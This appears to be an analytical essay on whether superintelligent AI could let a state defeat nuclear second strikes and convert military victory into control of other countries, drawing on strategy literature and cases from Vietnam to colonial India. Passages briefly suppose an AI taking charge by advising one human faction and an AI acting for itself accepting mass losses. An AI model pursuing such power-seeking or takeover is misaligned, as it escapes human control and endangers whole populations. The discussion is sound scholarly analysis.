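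Greater wealth does not obviously raise this limit. In the example, the American economy could grow a hundredfold without changing the comparison, unless growth made the concession more valuable or the cities easier to replace. Winter-Levy also cites North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength, but they have had little success in coercing it on issues it cares about. He accepts that AI could produce new kinds of pressure that avoid a military confrontation, but he describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

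The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only the nine states that have nuclear weapons and any allies they would risk nuclear war to defend. A great power with superintelligent AI could therefore face a firm limit in dealing with Russia or China but not with most other countries.

### Three ways the capability could fail

Lalwani described three ways in which a state could undermine a rival's second strike. It could destroy all the rival's weapons before the rival used them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command network that the rival's leaders would use to order retaliation. Or it could intercept the missiles in flight.

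An attacker must find nuclear weapons before it can destroy them. AI could help by combining data from many sensors and noticing faint patterns that human analysts miss. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding missile trucks, because the United States probably already collects more images than its analysts can examine. Submarines are harder to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even after a truck is found, its position has to be reported to the attacking forces, and the truck may move before their weapons reach it.

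Command networks have many parts, and governments duplicate the important ones. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some states have command bunkers deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might only delay retaliation, but the delay would give the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

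Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, but in most of the accounts that Horowitz draws on, it passes launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree over whether it was ever fully in service. With either design, attacking only the Soviet leadership would be a poor way to prevent retaliation.

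Interception has been the most expensive of the three to attempt. A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China and travels at about twenty times the speed of sound. The country launching it can add decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors they use up. Winter-Levy cites talk of the United States spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, some of which Russia is already developing.

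An attacker could also combine these methods. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a state with truly effective missile defences could strike first without having to destroy every enemy weapon. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that either an attack on the weapons or a missile shield would succeed alone, but finds it plausible that the attack could destroy enough weapons for the shield to intercept the rest.

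### When 95% or 99% is not enough

Suppose a state attacks a rival that has 300 warheads and destroys 95% of them, leaving 15. If the rival launches all 15 and the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21%. To have a 90% chance of losing no city, the attacker would need defences that stopped each warhead about 99.3% of the time. The rival can make this harder by building more warheads. If it had 600 and the attacker destroyed 95% of them, 30 would survive, and the chance of stopping them all with the original defences would fall to about 4%.

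If the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker finds each of them, independently, with 99% reliability, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. On average, one launcher would escape with its nuclear weapons. Raising the reliability to 99.9% would lift the chance of finding them all to about 90%. Missing a submarine would be even worse, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

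The second calculation assumes that missing one launcher does not affect the chance of missing another, so its figure of 37% is only an illustration. In practice, many errors would have a common cause. The same software would examine all the images, the launcher crews would have had the same training, and camouflage that worked once would probably work again. Shared errors can improve the odds of finding every launcher. In the extreme case, a single fault that occurs 1% of the time might cause every error. The attacker would then have a 99% chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 1% chance of finding none, although the reliability for each launcher would still be 99%.

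But common causes also make it harder for the attacker to know how reliable its system is. Suppose its sensors find each launcher 99.99% of the time under known conditions, which gives a 99% chance of finding all 100. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the rival has an undetected trick that would hide half the launchers, so that about 50 would survive. The overall chance of complete success falls to about 89%. Better sensors of the same kind could never raise it above 90%, because they would not make the trick any less likely.

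Testing would normally reduce such doubts, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack. A navy can practise following submarines in peacetime, and each one it follows will add to its confidence, but it needs another source of information to know how many it missed. It can't practise destroying all of an enemy's forces within a few minutes. Winter-Levy points out that a state also can't test its malware on the enemy's real command network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to use a model of the network, which would be least accurate where the enemy had kept its secrets best. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current simulation captures the whole of a nuclear command system in a real crisis. An enemy's system would be even harder for a government to simulate than its own.

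Superintelligent AI would presumably build better simulations, and it might infer much about secret systems from public information. But it would still have to guess how frightened people would behave in an unprecedented crisis. Lalwani asks what an American president would do on hearing that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still be unwilling to risk American cities on an untried plan.

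### Progress faster than rivals can adapt

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the survival of deterrence depends on how quickly the leader turns progress in AI into a military advantage and how quickly its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, its rivals' forces will be vulnerable at times. The Cold War offers a mild precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the Americans were never able to destroy the whole Soviet force in one attack.

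Next time the rival might not notice that it had fallen behind. Other governments can see a state launching satellites or building interceptors, but they can't easily see that its software has become much better at interpreting data it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such a hidden improvement could leave a rival exposed for longer. But the leader can't use a secret ability to make threats without revealing it, and the rival will then start to adapt, so a hidden breakthrough is mainly useful to a government that intends to attack.

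In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI had made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. At that rate, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for most of this century. Before the last one first went on patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retired.

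Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold figure rather than forecast it, and they report that experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. They still think the example has some basis. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate faint signals from undersea noise, and AI is beginning to help search for materials that could make detectors more sensitive, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

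In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that even a smaller acceleration could cause trouble, because defence planning depends on science and weapons programmes moving at compatible speeds. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If discoveries that used to take decades began to arrive every few years, a state might learn of a weakness in its deterrent long before it could fix it. As an example of a past surprise, they cite protein structure prediction, which they calculate would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s at the earlier rate of progress. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so they are not independent assessments.

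Protein structures are a favourable case for AI. Researchers had a large collection of correct answers to learn from, and proteins do not change shape to avoid detection. A navy that suspects its submarines are becoming easier to detect can alter their routes, use decoys, interfere with sensors, or keep the boats in home waters where it can protect them. It also has good reason to hide or falsify the data that an enemy's AI would learn from. Winter-Levy relies here on a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. That is reassuring if science continues at roughly its present pace. But if the forecast assumed an ordinary rate of progress and the actual rate were ten times as fast, 20 years of developments would arrive in two.

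Even with superintelligent AI, the sea would still be vast and noisy. Horowitz argues that monitoring it would take so many sensors that a state would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI, and that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. AI might help invent better components, but the state would still have to manufacture the sensors in huge numbers and place them, some in waters where a rival could remove them. Horowitz concedes that the danger would be greater if AI and these supporting technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

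As with electricity, armed forces would need time to absorb the new technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot assimilate it to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. An attacker would have to rewrite its plans, train its people and coordinate thousands of steps without alerting the enemy. The defender's institutions may be just as slow, but its task is easier because it only has to create enough doubt about the attack to deter it. It can do that by covering roads with netting or building dummy launchers, neither of which requires AI close to the frontier.

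Generous and colleagues are less confident that changes to existing weapons would be enough. They propose that the United States prepare a wide variety of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They expect that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to answer any attack with unacceptable damage, though they acknowledge that it could also start a destabilising arms race. On this view, nuclear retaliation would remain a limit only with continual effort, and a state without the necessary laboratories might not manage it.

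### Whether AI would make an attack affordable

Govind Pimpale, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach because its components were too expensive at the scale required, not because physics ruled them out. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an additional weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a state that relies on missile defence spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. AI could change the ratio by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork.

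By Pimpale's figures, two American launch companies put 28% to 48% of their spending into research and development and another 21% to 22% into administration and sales. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of providing the product. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. The tenfold saving he predicts would require large savings in production too. He argues that these are possible because much of a component's price also pays for design and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

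In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving on interceptors would only make the prices equal. To illustrate a reversal, he uses a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundredfold saving. Equal prices would still help a leader with a much larger economy, because it could afford to match every new missile. But a rival that put nine convincing decoys beside each warhead might force the leader to use ten interceptors, which would restore the original ten-to-one cost ratio.

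The leader would also have to build all this before rivals reacted. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years to build its planned missile shield, and calls it generous. A rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. The state also can't choose where the enemy launches from, so it needs far more orbiting interceptors than there are missiles. The essay puts the number needed to reliably destroy a single modern North Korean missile at more than 1,600. A leader with the automated factories that Binder describes might build the interceptors faster, but other governments would see them being launched.

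Pimpale accepts that a rival could respond by enlarging its arsenal, but expects a wide AI gap to make each round of competition more expensive for the rival than for the leader. This argument is more persuasive if the rival builds silos and submarines than if it relies on cheap deception. It is also more persuasive if the rival has no AI of its own, but most rivals that matter would have some.

### Waiting for the rival to weaken

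*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its forces. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might eventually become obsolete unless a country such as China supplied it with AI. The smaller nuclear powers would be more vulnerable still. In each case, the deterrent gives the state time, which is valuable only if the state can use it to improve its defences.

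The essay also describes a way of weakening a nuclear power without removing its weapons. The leading power could make a series of demands, none worth a nuclear war, while using propaganda and deniable sabotage to wear its rival down. Superhuman persuasion might help, though the rival's leaders could use their own AI advisers to expose false arguments. It is hard to know which demand would provoke retaliation. A government may put up with great losses and then react violently to a small insult, so the leading power's AI would have to predict or manipulate the judgement of a few people under pressure.

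This is a serious objection to the idea that working missiles guarantee a state's position for ever, but it is weaker as support for the third premise. The essay cites the Soviet Union as a nuclear power that lost without a military defeat. But the Soviet collapse came after four decades of competition, and the nuclear weapons outlasted the state that built them. A leading state that must wait for its rival to decline, and avoid provoking it in the meantime, is under a practical constraint.

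### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz examines a different danger, that AI will make nuclear war more likely even if nobody can carry out a disarming strike. He defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state feels pressure to start or escalate a war, so war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it. He finds reasonable arguments both for and against the view that AI will weaken this stability, and too little evidence to decide between them. He considers only AI systems built for particular tasks, not artificial general intelligence, so his conclusions apply to superintelligence only by extension.

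He suggests that attitudes to a military technology tend to pass through three stages. At first people expect too much of it and rely on it when they shouldn't, a tendency known as automation bias. After some failures they trust it less than it deserves. With experience their expectations come to match its performance. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system might not have questioned its warning.

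Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate nuclear decisions depends mainly on how confident it is in its own second strike. A confident state has little reason to hand these decisions to fast, poorly understood software, but one that fears losing its weapons may do so, or may let junior commanders launch on their own authority. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect nuclear powers to move towards hair-trigger alert as their weapons become easier to locate. Winter-Levy adds that some protective measures carry their own risks, since trucks that drive faster to avoid detection will have more accidents.

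This complicates the use of retaliation as a limit. A state that preserves its second strike by keeping its forces on constant alert does restrain its stronger rival, but it also raises the risk of a war that neither wants. Overconfidence could also make deterrence fail even when the weapons are secure. Leaders in Horowitz's first stage might trust an AI system's prediction that an attack would succeed, and discover the error only when the rival retaliated. The rival's weapons would have limited what those leaders could achieve, but would not have stopped them from attacking.

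### Physics, speed and tolerance of risk

Some of the disagreement is about physics. Experts differ over whether any practical sensor network could make the oceans transparent, and whether software can reliably tell a warhead from a good decoy. Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND, whom Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite, thinks some of these problems may be beyond any feasible amount of computing, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Patell and Guest cite a paper by Coates that finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely on technical grounds, even for the only state with powerful AI. They listed the paper as forthcoming in February 2026, and Coates does not appear to have published it by early October. Until it is out, other researchers can't check which technical conditions its conclusion depends on or what rate of progress it allows for.

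A larger part of the disagreement is about speed. Pimpale and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argue that a state well behind in AI could not adapt in time, whereas Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most nuclear powers to keep up by using cheap countermeasures. The two sides might agree about what a given sensor could detect and still disagree about whether a rival would have moved or hidden its weapons by the time the sensor was ready. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their assessment.

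The rest concerns how much risk a leader will accept. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for the gain at which a first strike becomes worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the loss from the attempt whether or not it succeeds. Let I be 1 and D be 100. With π at 0.37, the chance of finding all 100 launchers in the earlier example, the gain would have to be about 173. At 0.9 it would have to be about 12, and at 0.99 about 2. A leader who valued victory at 10 would therefore attack with a 99% chance of success but not with a 90% chance. A leader who valued victory the same but minded the loss of cities half as much, so that D is 50, would attack at 90%, because the required gain would be about 6.7.

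American strategists have long disagreed about how much it helps to destroy most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. One school, which Winter-Levy describes as dominant among academics, holds that destroying 90% of them achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The other, which has had more influence on American policy, favors "damage limitation" because it sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Better technology would not end this argument, since the two schools could agree on exactly how many warheads would get through and still disagree about how much the reduction matters.

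Leaders have sometimes accepted a real chance of nuclear war, as Rendall and colleagues observe of the United States in the Cuban missile crisis. They have also held back when they had the advantage, as American leaders did when only their country had the bomb. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an AI acting for itself might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, since the surviving 1% could rebuild and copies could replace what was lost. The author replies that a government might also come to care less about its civilians once machines had taken over their work. A rival's second strike would then deter that government less, even if the strike were as strong as before.

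## From winning a war to controlling a country

Most countries have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and a dominant state might find a way to disable the weapons of a country that has them. Suppose it does, and then defeats the enemy's army. The argument's fourth premise is that this kind of military superiority yields political control, but whether it does depends on what the winner wants.

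### Five aims

The winner of a war might want to destroy the losing country, disarm it, keep it or others out of some territory or activity, force its government to change a policy, or govern it. These aims require very different amounts of cooperation from the people on the losing side.

| Aim | What the defeated have to do |
|---|---|
| Destroy | Nothing |
| Disarm | Nothing, if the winner can find every weapon; otherwise, reveal the hidden ones |
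| Keep others out | Stay away, which the winner can enforce at the boundary |
| Compel a change of policy | Their leaders have to give in, and their officials have to carry out the decision |
| Govern | Nearly everyone has to obey every day, and many have to work, give evidence and staff offices |

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 kept it out without any help from Iraqis. Disarming Iraq was harder. The ceasefire required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and United Nations inspectors spent seven years checking whether it had. When the United States invaded in 2003, it still didn't know that Iraq had no stockpiles left. A winner that can't search freely may be unable to tell a disarmed enemy from one that has hidden its weapons well.

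A state can compel a government without fighting. In the late 1940s the United States pressed the Netherlands to settle with Indonesian nationalists by threatening to cut off its Marshall Plan aid. This required a Dutch government that could order its army to stop. If a winner has killed or scattered the enemy's leaders, nobody is left who can comply with its demands, so destroying a government can make it harder to get the country to adopt a policy.

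### Why victory itself might not come easily

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that AGI would give a country easy victories, let alone control. He asks what AGI would do for the first country to have it, and considers better decisions separately from faster ones. He doesn't try to predict whether anyone will build it.

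A clever attacker can exploit a defender who always defends in the same way, so competent defenders make themselves unpredictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough reserves to guard only one. An attack succeeds 80% of the time on the unguarded road and 20% of the time on the guarded one. If the defender tosses a coin and keeps the result secret, the attack succeeds half the time whichever road the attacker takes, however intelligent the attacker is.

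Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example. The Germans deceived their enemies about where the main attack would come, but they also took an enormous risk. If the French and British generals had recognized the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have identified the best available gamble, but it could still have failed. Current AI also makes elementary mistakes despite its impressive successes. Weisiger thinks a military AGI might have similar weaknesses, especially when it was new, and that enemies would look for them.

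The coin toss is a good defence against a cleverer attacker, but only as long as the odds on each road stay the same and the result stays secret. An attacker with overwhelmingly better equipment could change both. If new weapons raised the attacker's chances to 95% on the unguarded road and 90% on the guarded one, the attack would succeed at least nine times in ten however the defender randomised. Better sensors might also reveal where the reserves were.

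Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outclass people in cyberspace, but he points out that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. Precautions against human hackers would also hinder an AI. He writes that an AGI would have no reliable way to reach an air-gapped computer, meaning one kept off every outside network. But the Stuxnet worm did reach the controls of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no connection to the internet, probably on a memory stick.

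On land, defenders can spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. Even if an AGI found the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, it could still lose many soldiers and much equipment. Speed might change this, because drone swarms could overwhelm local defences and constant monitoring could leave nowhere to hide. Weisiger replies that every successful weapon becomes the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. Modern firepower destroys so much that an army using AGI would constantly need new machines, and the rate of resupply would limit what the AGI could do. He expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that don't use it at all. But he thinks AGI would add less against an advanced army that had ordinary AI, because armies would gain much of the benefit of speed before AGI arrived.

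The resupply argument is weaker against a state with the automated factories that Binder describes. Weisiger is mostly thinking of wars between near equals, and a state that produced 16 times as many drones as its enemy could lose most of them and keep fighting.

Weisiger's argument about politics doesn't depend on how the state wins. The United States had more than enough military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the form of government it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI-made propaganda would change this. It might confuse people, but he thinks no message could make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. People who suspected that a machine had written every message favourable to the occupier might resist more stubbornly. This is a conjecture about a kind of propaganda nobody has seen yet, but researchers have spent half a century studying the more general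 claim that strong armies often fail to get political results from weak opponents.

### How often the weaker side wins

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asked why industrial powers had conquered colonies so easily but began losing to the same peoples after 1945. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and had to concede defeat. The United States later sent half a million and also withdrew.

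Mack attributes this to the two sides' unequal stakes. The insurgents have a foreign army in their country, so for them the war is total. The foreign power is in no danger of invasion, so its war is limited and has to compete for money and men with everything else its public and government want. The insurgents can win without defeating the foreign army if they stay in the field while casualties, taxes, conscription and inflation turn more and more of the foreign power's people against the war. In 1954 the Vietminh, the Vietnamese nationalist forces, won the battle of Dien Bien Phu. The battle involved only 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but the shock of losing it left the French government politically unable to continue the war.

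If an occupying army spreads out to control territory, insurgents can attack its small garrisons one at a time, but concentrating its troops leaves whole districts unguarded. Sending more troops would help with both problems but would add to the opposition at home.

Mack presents this as a framework and thinks there have been too few such wars for a statistical test. He also discusses cases in which the stronger side succeeded. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it believed its security was at stake. It could also hide its losses and forbid protest. But Mack expected long wars to divide the rulers of closed societies too. In 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew their dictatorship.

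Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tried to measure how often the weaker side wins. He took wars fought between 1800 and 1998 from a standard data set and calculated each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them. His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives a similar figure for 200 wars. The stronger side won 88.2% of the wars in the first half of the 19th century, 79.5% in the second half, 65.1% in the first half of the 20th century and 48.8% in the second half.

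Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the weaker side only survived some of the wars it is counted as winning. He also left technology out of his measure of power. A small country with very advanced technology could count as the weaker side, so his figures are an imperfect guide to a state whose main advantage is superintelligent AI.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by whether the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 63%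 of the time. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 for matched ones. In his view, the delay gives opposition at home time to grow.

The theory fits the long guerrilla wars well, but it explains fewer cases than these percentages suggest. By his figures, only about 22 of 170 wars were mismatched. The weaker side therefore won roughly 14 mismatched wars and 36 matched ones, so most of its victories came in wars the theory predicted it would lose.

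### Vietnam and Afghanistan

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. They wanted a viable, independent, non-communist South Vietnam and pursued that goal in several ways at once, with very different results.

From 1965 to 1968 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam to compel it to stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, reported that the destroyed targets had no military value, and the bombing strengthened the North's resolve. But American troops destroyed North Vietnamese units in conventional battles so regularly that the North learned to avoid such battles. Against the guerrillas, the US Army relied on artillery and air strikes that also killed many civilians and turned potential allies against it.

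Some of the American methods worked better. The Phoenix programme, which killed guerrilla leaders, severely disrupted the guerrillas' organisation. The Strategic Hamlets programme moved villagers into fortified settlements to cut guerrillas off from food and information. But corrupt South Vietnamese officials stole the money and supplies, and many of the villagers they abandoned began to support the guerrillas. US Marines had some success defending villages alongside local volunteers, but the work was slow and drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's inability to protect its citizens.

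Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969. The North fought on for another four years because it correctly expected American public opinion to force a withdrawal. The United States had been good at destroying armed units but bad at changing the North's policy. Its whole aim depended on a competent South Vietnamese government, which it could not supply from outside.

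The initial fighting went even better in Afghanistan. In late 2001, American aircraft and a small number of special forces, working with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The summary of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book cites this as a war the United States won in a few months. Over the next twenty years, the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, by a widely used estimate, and built an Afghan army and police force with a nominal strength of about 300,000. In the summer of 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the army collapsed within weeks. Many of its soldiers existed only on the payroll, and others saw no reason to die for a government that was losing American protection.

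In Afghanistan, the United States easily achieved its aim of overthrowing the government, but not its aim of establishing one that could last without American support. The war could therefore fairly be called a quick victory in 2002 and a defeat in 2021.

### Mexico and India

The Spaniards in Mexico did turn a military victory into lasting rule. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove him out with heavy losses, even though he had steel, horses and guns and they didn't. He recovered in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Meanwhile smallpox, to which the Mexicans had no immunity, killed the new emperor and a large part of the capital's population. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. His technological lead was much the same as the year before, but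 the balance of numbers had shifted heavily in his favor.

The Spaniards then left local nobles in charge of many towns, who collected tribute and organised labour for them. A commenter in Katja Grace's reading group notes that the rebels who had joined Cortés wrongly expected to keep a favoured position afterwards. Tlaxcala kept some privileges for centuries, but most of his other allies got little. Over the following century, disease and harsh treatment killed most of the population, by many estimates more than four-fifths, which made organised resistance much harder.

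A state with superintelligent AI could look for similar divisions in a society it wanted to conquer. Kokotajlo expected an AI to find local allies as Cortés did, and imagined it advising one side on strategy in a war between human factions and ending up in charge. That is a plausible route to victory, though the conqueror would still have to keep its allies. A modern state could reproduce the effects of smallpox only by killing much of the population it meant to govern.

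Around 1900, Britain administered India, a country of almost 300 million people, with about a thousand senior civil servants, nearly all of them British. Under them, Indians did most of the tax collection, record-keeping and policing. Hereditary princes ruled about two-fifths of the territory under British supervision. Britain rewarded this help with salaries, titles and local power, and often left religious and family law alone to avoid provoking people.

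This dependence was dangerous. In 1857 the East India Company, which then governed on Britain's behalf, had more than 200,000 Indian soldiers and only about 40,000 British ones. Many of the Indian soldiers rebelled. The British regained control partly because other Indian troops, especially from the Punjab, fought for them and most of the princes stayed loyal. Afterwards Britain raised the proportion of British soldiers, which was safer but more expensive. By 1946, Indian sailors had mutinied and the main Indian parties were demanding independence. British officials doubted they could rely on Indian forces much longer, and Britain left the following year.

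Local intermediaries can make control quick and cheap when enough of them cooperate. The Americans who occupied Japan in 1945 kept the emperor and the civil service and gave most of their orders through them, and the country changed much as the Americans wished. So the fourth premise is sometimes true. But in Japan, as in India, the occupier depended on people who could have made governing far harder, so it had a practical reason to consider what they would accept.

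### Limited means or limited will

A defender of the fourth premise can object that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan because it was unwilling to commit more resources or kill more people. Mack's own evidence supports this. At their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population, and he describes the constraints on sending more as political, not material. In 1967 McNamara concluded that only something close to genocide could bring North Vietnam to its breaking point, if it had one. If he was right, American leaders may have had a way to win that they refused to use. Vietnam would then be evidence that morality is the main constraint on a great power.

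Superintelligent AI would also weaken the process that Mack describes. Insurgents win by making the war a burden on people in the occupying country. If machines did the fighting, the occupier would lose few soldiers and need no conscripts. An occupation that took 2% of national output would take only 0.25% once output had grown eightfold. The occupier could then stay for decades without much opposition at home, and the insurgents' plan to outlast it would fail.

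Brutality has sometimes worked, too. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and broke their resistance after felling much of the forest that protected them. Britain won the South African War of 1899 to 1902 with the help of concentration camps, in which as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism can win a war but "invariably backfires" if the aim is long-term political control. His example is Algeria, where the French army used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, and the resulting outrage helped to end French rule within a few years. "Invariably" seems too strong, since Russia still rules Chechnya, although it has had to fight for it again more than once.

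A lack of will explains only part of what happened in Vietnam. According to Arreguín-Toft, American leaders limited the war because they feared a larger one would bring in China and start a third world war. That is a practical constraint, and other powers could impose it again. The Soviet Union had far fewer scruples in Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989. Estimates of the Afghan dead often reach a million, yet the Soviet army failed to defeat the resistance. The government it left behind survived for three years, until Moscow's money and supplies stopped.

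More killing wouldn't have given the United States what it wanted in South Vietnam. Destroying the North would have removed the South's most dangerous enemy, but the South would still have needed honest officials and citizens who thought their government was worth defending. Greater will therefore makes it easier to destroy a country, disarm it, and keep others out for as long as the winner chooses to stay. It also helps to compel a government, which has less reason to hold out if it expects the pressure to last forever. It helps least with governing, because people who have lost relatives to an occupier are unlikely to serve it loyally as police or civil servants.

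But a ruthless state that wanted a country's land or minerals, and had enough robots to work them, might drive the inhabitants out instead of governing them. The need for cooperation protects people only if the conqueror has a use for them. Otherwise, they would have to rely on its conscience or on outside help.

### Occupation by machine

Occupiers have needed collaborators partly because a foreign soldier can't tell a guerrilla from a farmer. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea. Arreguín-Toft concludes that an army fighting guerrillas must either make the sea transparent or dry it up by killing, expelling or imprisoning the people. Automated surveillance could expose guerrillas far more than Russia did in the forests of Chechnya. An AI system could use cameras, drones, phone records and electronic payments to track where everybody went and whom they met, which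 would do the work of informers. Robots could also take over policing.

Occupying a country with robots might be cheap. American military doctrine has recommended at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants when fighting an insurgency. A country of 40 million people, about the population of Afghanistan in 2021, would therefore need 800,000. At $30,000 each, the price Binder uses for a working robot, 800,000 robots would cost $24 billion, or about 1% of what the United States spent on the war it lost in Afghanistan. Nobody can yet build a robot that polices a village at that price, and maintenance and communications would add a great deal. But even at ten times the cost, the total would be only about 10% of what the United States spent. That many robots could also guard every district at once, so the occupier would no longer have to choose between spreading its forces out and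 concentrating them.

Surveillance has to be very accurate to be useful against insurgents, because they are rare. Suppose 40,000 of the 40 million people are insurgents, and the system identifies 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 39,600 insurgents and 400,000 innocent people, so if everyone flagged were arrested, more than nine in ten arrests would be mistakes. Arrests on that scale could create more insurgents than they removed. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about nine in ten arrests would be correct. Superintelligent AI might well reach that accuracy, although insurgents would try to look ordinary and to make ordinary people look suspicious.

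Even perfect surveillance would mainly produce obedience rather than useful cooperation. A camera can't easily reveal that an engineer at work has noticed a fault and kept quiet about it. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Its troops and their allies took control of the country in about a day and met almost no armed resistance, but Soviet leaders could not find enough local politicians willing to form a new government. They had to take the country's reformist leaders to Moscow, pressure them into signing an agreement, and leave Alexander Dubček at the head of the ruling party until the following April. Better surveillance would have helped Soviet leaders identify their opponents, but it would not have given them popular ministers willing to cooperate.

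The strength of this reply depends on how much the occupier needs from the population. If AI and robots could run the factories, hospitals and tax offices, the occupier might not need candid engineers or popular ministers. If it wanted only a quiet territory, it could come close to getting one, as long as the system kept working and the occupier's own people were willing to operate it. But it would still need people to cooperate by choice if it wanted a productive society, or one that would stay loyal if the machines failed.

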